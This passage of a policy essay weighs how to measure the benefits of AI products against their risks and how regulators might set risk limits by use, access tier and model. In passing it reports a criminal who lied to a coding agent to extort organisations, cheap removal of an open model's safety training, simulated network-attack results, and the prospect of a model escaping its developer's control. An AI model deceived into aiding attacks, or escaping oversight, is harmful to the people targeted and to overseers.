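When the researchers asked about map apps, users still wanted the apps to exist, so the students were not just expressing a dislike of technology companies. The students who took part in the deactivation study may have been unusually unhappy with the platform, since only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey agreed to join. But Bursztyn and colleagues included only TikTok users in their main result. *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that adding students who did not use TikTok raised the average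 payment for a joint exit from $24 to $43.

Companion chatbots may create less of a trap, since a user can enjoy one whether or not her friends have one. The trap seems worse with AI that helps people compete. A student might prefer that nobody used AI to write essays but use it anyway to keep up with classmates. If an economist asked each student separately how much she would have to be paid to stop, the answers could add up to a large benefit even if the students would all prefer that everyone stopped.

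### Surveys and usage records

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover many kinds of work. In *AI in Science*, a team from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026). The scientists believed AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

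Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. If the seven hours saved do not already exclude checking time, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking saves about five. The survey also found that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. An idea has little value to patients until somebody tests it, so producing ideas faster does not bring cures much closer if laboratories can't keep up.

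People also confuse speed with value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour. Without AI, the chart would have taken days, and she would never have bothered to make it. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported very large gains in value, and concluded that the two whose finished work it could see had both exaggerated.

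Productivity gains reported by workers also seem to show up less often in company profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Of those who used AI in their jobs, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

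*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses work records from about 700 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, increased the amount of code written by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. But the number of finished pieces of software work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing the extra code had become a bottleneck, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed correcting.

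Profit is an imperfect measure of benefit. If all the firms in an industry save money with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving their profits flat. A firm can also make more money by using AI to take customers from a rival, without society gaining anything.

AI companies have usage records that outsiders can't collect. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT, and found that they asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can't show what the scientists would have achieved without AI, and how often a scientist uses a chatbot doesn't show how much it helped.

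### How benefits get overstated

Revenue is an unreliable measure of what a product does for society, though companies often present it as evidence. It can greatly understate the benefit. Worldwide consumer revenue from the leading AI tools was about $14 billion in 2025, a small fraction of what American users alone said the tools were worth to them. Revenue can also overstate the benefit, as when TikTok earns money from users who would prefer that it did not exist.

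Forecasts are easy to mistake for results. Liao and colleagues report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is useful, but it is a forecast, like the programmers' prediction that AI would save them 24% of their time. A regulator could ask companies to list achieved and expected benefits separately, and later check how many of the expected benefits were achieved.

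Companies other than frontier developers might also count all of a product's benefits but only the harm it adds. At the hospital whose doctors already prevent 95 deaths a year and cause two, B's maker could claim 100 lives saved against eight extra deaths, a gain of 92. A consistent comparison would count only the five extra lives B saves against the eight extra deaths, a net loss of three lives. The mistake is hard to spot because each number in the maker's claim is true.

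The last error is to count benefits that a rival would soon have provided anyway. If a rival would release an equally good screening aid six months later, launching B now adds only six months of benefit. Compared with no screening, that is a net 45 lives saved, half of B's yearly total of 90, however long patients use it. Companies racing each other are especially likely to make this error, because each expects the others to launch soon.

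### A benefit statement for A and B

A short statement can keep these points in view. The entries below are invented, like the products.

| | Product A (novelty chatbot) | Product B (screening aid) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Enjoyment, valued by what users would accept to give A up | Deaths from cancer |
| Who gains | A's 1 million users | Patients whose tumours B finds in time |
| Compared with | Other pastimes, including other chatbots | No screening, or doctors without AI |
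| How long | One year, then a new survey | Until the next major version |
| Is AI needed? | Yes, for open conversation | Not if more doctors would do as well |

For A, the low estimate of $5 million a year assumes that other chatbots would provide most of the same enjoyment. The high estimate of $60 million assumes that a few users value A very highly. For B, the low estimate of 30 deaths prevented assumes that many of the tumours it finds were harmless, and the high estimate is 150. Each product still causes ten deaths a year, valued at $50 million in A's case. The doctors still save a net 93 lives.

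| Estimate | A: benefit | A: net benefit | B: deaths prevented | B: net lives saved, against no screening | B: net lives saved, against doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5 million | −$45 million | 30 | 20 | −73 |
| Central | $20 million | −$30 million | 100 | 90 | −3 |
| High | $60 million | +$10 million | 150 | 140 | 47 |

Where no doctors are available, B saves lives on every estimate, so the large uncertainty about its effect doesn't change the answer. Where doctors already screen patients, whether B saves lives depends on which estimate is right. The choice of comparison therefore affects the answer more than a very precise estimate of deaths prevented would.

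We can also work out how much it is worth paying to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the central estimate has a 50% chance of being right and the others 25% each. On average, A then loses about $24 million a year, so a regulator using the net-benefit test would refuse it. A perfect study would change that decision only if the high estimate turned out to be right, so it is worth

25% × $10 million = $2.5 million

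for each year that A would be on sale. For B, where doctors are available, the average result is a loss of eight lives a year, and the hospital would keep its doctors. A perfect trial would be worth 25% × 47, or about 12 lives a year, which is nearly $60 million at $5 million per life. It makes sense to spend far more on testing B than on testing A, even though B's average result looks like a reason to give up on it.

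The harm should also be estimated as a range. If A caused three deaths a year instead of ten, it would pass on its central estimate, so a better count of the deaths might be more useful than another survey of its users.

### Who should have to prove the benefit?

Drug companies have to prove a benefit, while the NRC normally presumes one. American advertising law falls in between, since the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC used this rule against Workado, but it does not help much with novelties, because a company that promises only that its chatbot is fun has made no factual claim the FTC could test.

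There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company. It has the usage records, it can run a trial by giving a new feature to some users before others, and it receives the profits. Critics who had to prove that a product was useless would lack access to most of the evidence.

The best argument against this is that proof takes time. If patients would otherwise get no screening, a two-year trial that kept B from everyone would result in 180 deaths that B would have prevented. A small company might also be unable to afford a trial that a large one easily could. A design like MASAI's could reduce the harm from delay, because every woman in that trial still got screened and about half got the AI straight away. A health service could likewise introduce B in some hospitals before others, choosing the order at random, and compare the results.

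The burden of proof could also depend on what harm the company is using the benefit to justify. A company doesn't need to prove that people enjoy a harmless chatbot, but it would need evidence to argue that their enjoyment outweighs ten deaths a year, and stronger evidence if the deaths are among people who don't use it. Tying the burden to the harm would give companies another reason to play down the harm, so someone else would have to check the risk estimate first.

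No matter who has to prove the benefit, it would be better if the company that made the AI did not do all the measuring. Google's economists studied Gemini, Anthropic's studied Claude and OpenAI's studied ChatGPT. These studies may have been careful, but outsiders can't easily repeat them. Chen and Stratton had a better arrangement with Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied their data. Jellyfish could check their manuscript for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

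### Benefits nobody can foresee

Some of the greatest benefits of a new technology may be impossible to list in advance. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI will be more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb made people more productive, but the gains stopped growing once everyone had one. Other inventions raise productivity for much longer, because people keep building on them or using them to make discoveries. The microscope eventually helped scientists develop antibiotics, which nobody could have included in a benefit statement when it was invented.

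A general-purpose model could be this kind of invention, so valuing it only by its present uses may be too strict. But a company that claims credit for unknown benefits should also allow for unknown harms, and there is no obvious reason to expect the benefits to be larger. Any product's maker can appeal to unforeseen benefits, so such appeals don't help a regulator choose between products.

Undiscovered benefits are a better reason for continuing research than for selling a dangerous product to millions of people. A few thousand researchers can discover a lot about what a model is good for, but they will miss some uses that only the public would think of. That is a reason to release a model widely once the risk is low, and to review refusals every few years.

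A regulator can also ask how large the unforeseen benefit would have to be to change the decision. For A, that benefit would have to be worth $30 million a year, one and a half times the value of the enjoyment its users now get. Where doctors already screen patients, B would need to save just over three more lives a year.

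## Should regulators and AI companies set different risk limits for different uses?

Once a company has evidence that its product does some good, a regulator could decide how much risk that good justifies for each product separately, or set a risk threshold in advance for each class of use. Thresholds by class save work, but they give companies a reason to place a product in whichever class has the loosest threshold. They also do little about dangers that come from the model itself, such as someone stealing it.

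### Why set the limit before estimating the risk?

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds fixed in advance because companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate. But a company can then meet the threshold by producing a low estimate. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also divide a dangerous scenario into steps and ask different people to estimate each one, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

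If benefits count when choosing a risk threshold, a more useful activity can have a looser one. The threshold can also depend on who is exposed. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where the risk falls on schools, hospitals and prisons.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the more legitimate body to set these thresholds, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Regulators also have better incentives, since they don't earn money from the product. But their limits are not very consistent. The acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. That is a 100,000-fold difference, whereas the net-benefit test allowed product B, the screening aid, to be only 25 times as dangerous as product A, the novelty chatbot. Differences in benefit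 probably explain little of the variation in regulators' limits, because most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere and few have compared costs and benefits systematically.

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are poor and capabilities are easier to test. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then work out how capable a model could be before the risk became too high. A company that exceeded a risk threshold could also have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to stop the release.

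This is what they mean by letting risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. The approach is sensible when the estimates are unreliable, but it allows the excuses that a fixed threshold was meant to prevent. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax by arguing that the capability is very useful or the estimates are unreliable. It would be safer to give that discretion to a regulator than to the company that wants to release the model.

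### A common minimum

Each frontier AI company currently writes its own risk thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that no authoritative set exists and that many thresholds rely on capability tests with little connection to evidence about harm.

Two models released in April 2026 show the result. In a simulated attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks, so the company added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold and did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview, the more capable model, but Anthropic restricted it anyway.

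Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this example to argue for a common minimum that every company measures in the same way. A company could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones. For cyberattacks, they also estimate how the harm changes with the way a company releases a model:

harm under a given form of access = *s* × harm under public access.

Here *s* is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower if only vetted customers can, and it can be higher if anyone can download the model. Using illustrative figures, Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, *s* would have to fall to about 0.015.

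These dollar figures are very uncertain and leave out how the model helps people defend their computers, so they can't show whether public access would do more harm than good. But they show how a model's risk could be acceptable if only a small group of vetted users had access, and unacceptable if the public did.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. There is also no body that could enforce a common minimum. California's SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, not for missing a standard shared with other companies.

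### Five designs applied to A and B

Two hypothetical AI applications, A and B, each expose 1 million people to a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death. A gives its users $20 million of enjoyment a year and B prevents 100 deaths. Regulators could treat them in at least five ways.

| Design | Product A (novelty chatbot) | Product B (screening aid) | Who has to judge worth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit for every use | Same answer as B | Same answer as A | Nobody, once the limit exists |
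| Ceiling, with benefit counting below it | Refused | Allowed | The regulator, for every product |
| List of refused trivial uses | Refused if the list includes novelty chatbots | Not affected | Whoever writes the list |
| Stronger proof of benefit as risk rises | Refused until it is safer | Allowed where patients have no other screening | The regulator, more carefully for riskier products |
| Access limited by user and purpose | Open to adults who pass a check | Open to doctors, for suitable patients | Whoever approves users |

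If every use has the same risk limit, a company gains nothing by relabeling its product as a different use. But a limit strict enough to block a product with little benefit also blocks an equally risky product with a large benefit. Regulators can avoid this by setting a maximum risk for all products and considering benefit only below that maximum. They would then have to estimate the benefit of every product whose risk is below the maximum but too high to accept regardless of benefit.

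A list of refused uses needs less work but can be very wasteful. Suppose there are 100 novelty chatbots, each worth $20 million a year to its users, and A is the only one that kills anyone. Refusing the whole class would prevent $50 million of harm but destroy $2 billion of enjoyment. The list would make more sense if it named trivial uses that also endanger particular people, such as chatbots in toys for small children. The European Commission's essential-use idea allows only the uses that society needs, so it would refuse all 100.

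A regulator could instead ask for better evidence of benefit as the risk increases, for example as follows.

| Yearly risk of death | Evidence that the company must provide |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | None |
| From 1 in a million to just under 1 in 100,000 | The central estimate of benefit is greater than the harm |
| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Even the low estimate of benefit is greater than the harm |
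| Above 1 in 10,000 | No evidence is enough |

A fails because the previous section's low estimate of its benefit was $5 million, far less than its $50 million of harm. If its maker cut the risk to 1 in a million, the harm would fall to $5 million, and the central benefit estimate of $20 million would be enough for A to pass. B's low estimate was 30 deaths prevented and 10 caused, so it passes where patients would otherwise get no screening but fails where doctors already screen them.

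Under this design, A's maker can proceed by providing better evidence or by making the product safer, which also reduces the evidence it needs. But a company that understates the risk benefits twice, because it makes its product look safer and also avoids the demand for proof.

The same product can do more good than harm if its maker limits who can use it. Suppose that a tenth of A's users are children or people at risk of suicide, and that they account for eight of the ten deaths. If A's maker could keep all of them out, the other 900,000 users would get $18 million of enjoyment and suffer two deaths, or $10 million of harm, so A would do more good than harm. If more than about a fifth of the excluded people got in anyway, A would again do more harm than good.

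B could benefit too. In the first section's example, everyone B saved was over 60 and everyone it killed was younger. Offering it only to people over 60 would save the same 100 people and avoid all ten deaths.

### Who gets the most capable models?

AI companies already limit access by user and purpose, especially in cybersecurity, where the same ability helps both defenders and attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

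Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It therefore chose them partly by how much good their access could do, but required them to meet security standards first.

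Anthropic now sells Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 under different rules, although its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

Security teams can also apply for exemptions from some of the safeguards on other Claude models. Anthropic offers two levels, Defense Access and Red Team Access. By default the exemption covers only internal use, such as work on the organisation's own code, and applicants who want to use it for other people must apply separately. Participants normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can check for misuse. Anthropic still blocks prohibited uses for all vetted participants (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

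*OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme was growing from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who pass stricter checks get a model with fewer restrictions. For its Daybreak tools, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion is a test of benefit to other people, which few of the laws in earlier sections apply to users.

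The companies normally decide who qualifies, but governments can overrule them. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

These schemes plausibly make a dangerous capability available where it does the most good, but it is harder to establish that they keep it away from everyone else. Anterola and colleagues think vetted access might reduce the risk enough, but only if independent auditors confirm that the identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards work. Reducing exposure to 1.5% of the public level would be hard for any system that relies on applicants telling the truth.

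### A toy sold as a tutor

Suppose a regulator allows toys a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million and educational software 1 in 100,000. A company that makes a talking bear can then call it a tutor and be allowed ten times the risk without changing how it works. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies may exploit the definitions in any classification system. General-purpose models make this easier because they don't fit neatly into one class.

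In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with stricter controls at each higher tier. A regulator would assess a system's capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The system would then be placed in the highest tier it reached on any of these. Because the declared purpose could raise a system's tier but not lower it, a company couldn't get looser controls for a powerful system by declaring it educational.

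The drawback of this rule is that a good purpose cannot justify a looser limit either. B's maker would get no credit for the lives B saves. Usefulness still matters under Toh and Jain's scheme, because people with a legitimate need can get access to the top tier, but it does not lower the standard for everyone.

A regulator that wants to give B more credit could make the looser limit depend on evidence instead of a label. The bear's maker would have to show how much children learn from it. If they learn a great deal, calling it a tutor is accurate and the looser limit is justified. If the maker has only added a few spelling exercises to a toy, the small benefit would justify very little extra risk. Keeping the limits for different classes fairly close together would also help, since a fivefold difference, like the one between American smoke detectors and self-luminous products, gives makers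 less incentive to seek the looser limit than a hundredfold one.

Another safeguard is to set limits by users' age. A strict limit for anything young children use would cover the bear whether it was sold as a toy, a tutor or a night light. Companies can also mislabel the age a product is meant for, but a regulator can check who uses a product more easily than it can decide what the product is for.

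### Capabilities that spread beyond the approved use

Permitting a product for one use does not stop people from using it for another. Jackson and colleagues recount how, in early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. He lied to the agent about what he was doing. A user's stated purpose is therefore poor protection, so the companies' schemes also verify identity and keep records.

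Once people can download a model, even that protection disappears. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of one open model for less than $200 of computing. The developer can't monitor the copies, correct them or take them back, and its original safety tests are weak evidence of how safe an altered version is.

The best reply is to make the limit depend on how a model is released. A company could offer a dangerous capability only through its own servers, where it can withdraw access, and could allow downloads of models too weak to do much harm. Toh and Jain concede that models will still leak and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

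Restricting access can be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers. If defenders get a model a year before attackers do, they can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find, and those repairs last after the restriction stops being useful. This argument works well for software but is weaker for dangers where a head start helps little or nobody uses the extra time.

### What regulators don't know

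A regulator that sets limits by use has to understand both the danger and the benefit of products that change quickly. Koessler and colleagues point out that knowledge about the danger is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about society's weak points and the people who might exploit them, so neither can estimate the danger well alone.

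A single limit wouldn't remove this difficulty, because someone would still have to estimate the risk. It would only remove the need to estimate the benefit, which for products such as B may be better measured than the risk. The regulator can also reduce its work by judging products in broad classes and asking for more evidence only in doubtful or dangerous cases. A company can propose its own way of meeting the limit, so the regulator doesn't have to prescribe the safeguards.

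Checking the company's case still takes expertise. Toh and Jain would have an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, assign systems to tiers. Such a body could test models, but it would have no special knowledge of what users enjoy or patients need. An advisory panel like those radiation regulators use would help with that.

### Experiments and small companies

Limits by use may also prevent people from discovering what a product is good for, but a company can find out without having a million users. At A's risk of 1 in 100,000, a one-year trial with 10,000 informed adults would be expected to cause 0.1 deaths, compared with ten a year among a million users. A regulator could allow such trials even for uses on the refused list and reconsider the list when it had the results.

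Toh and Jain's middle tier serves a similar purpose for researchers and developers. Registration and monitoring requirements increase with a system's capability, so someone trying out a fairly weak model would face few obstacles. This seems a reasonable compromise, although some people will not experiment if a company is recording what they do.

Demands for proof also favour companies that can afford to provide it. Suppose a trial costs $5 million, which is 1% of B's annual benefit. A new company whose screening aid is just as good but has a fiftieth of the patients prevents two deaths a year, so the same trial would cost half its annual benefit. The trial might also fail to show that the aid works, since a difference of two deaths among 20,000 patients would be hard to distinguish from chance.

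The small company's product is also expected to cause only 0.2 deaths a year, so a regulator could accept weaker evidence at first and require a full trial once more people use it. Several small companies could test their products in one publicly funded trial, each against the same comparison group. This would cost taxpayers money, but the results would be more trustworthy than those of a trial run by the seller. Regulators should also consider the risk to each patient, as well as societal risk. The small company's patients each face the same danger as B's, so they have an equal claim to basic safety checks.

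Restricted access can favour large organisations even more directly. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco. Choosing organisations whose failure would hurt the most people naturally means choosing large ones. An independent security researcher can apply for a Claude exemption, but Anthropic currently offers individuals only the Defense level.

Sharing the results can spread some of the benefit. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Glasswing partners may now pass what they find to smaller banks outside the programme. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer has urged OpenAI to allow the same. A warning makes a small bank safer, but the bank still depends on a larger competitor to look for the flaw and report it promptly. OpenAI's wider programme reduces this dependence, but OpenAI has many more users to check.

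### Harms that limits by use cannot reach

Setting different risk limits for different uses works when stopping the use would stop the harm. If a talking toy gives a child dangerous advice, taking the toy off the market ends that danger. The same is true of a screening aid that raises false alarms or a hiring tool that discriminates. In each case, a regulator can hold the product's seller or operator responsible.

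Other harms come from a model's existence. Suppose a model supports both A and B, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will steal it and use it to kill a million people. The expected harm from theft is 1,000 deaths a year, and A and B add ten each. Banning A would reduce the total from 1,020 to 1,010. The ban might be right for A's users, but about 99% of the expected harm would remain. Much the same applies to a model that might escape its developer's control.

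Here the limit has to apply to the model and its developer. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds for developers are especially justified where a single event could do great harm and no company further down the chain could be held accountable. A regulator setting such a limit can still count benefits, but only those that depend on building the model, and it should not let gains from the model's best uses hide losses from its worst.

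The limit might also have to tighten faster than the number of possible victims rises. Dutch nuclear regulation requires an accident that could kill ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely. A limit based only on expected deaths would require it to be ten times less likely.

It is less clear how to combine the limits for different dangers. For rocket launches, American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total, which lets an operator accept more of one danger if it reduces the others. Ziosi and colleagues consider adding up risks an unsolved problem for frontier AI, where the dangers range from theft and loss of control to discrimination. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. It probably should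 when the risk is a catastrophe, because reducing false alarms in a hospital does not protect the people a catastrophe would kill.

Developers often use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. Internal use avoids many of the dangers of public access. According to Anterola and colleagues' figures, it was also the only form of access clearly within their acceptable range for cyberattacks. But a system used only internally could still be stolen or escape, so a limit on those dangers has to apply during training and internal use, when there may not yet be a specific application, such as a toy or a screening aid, to classify.
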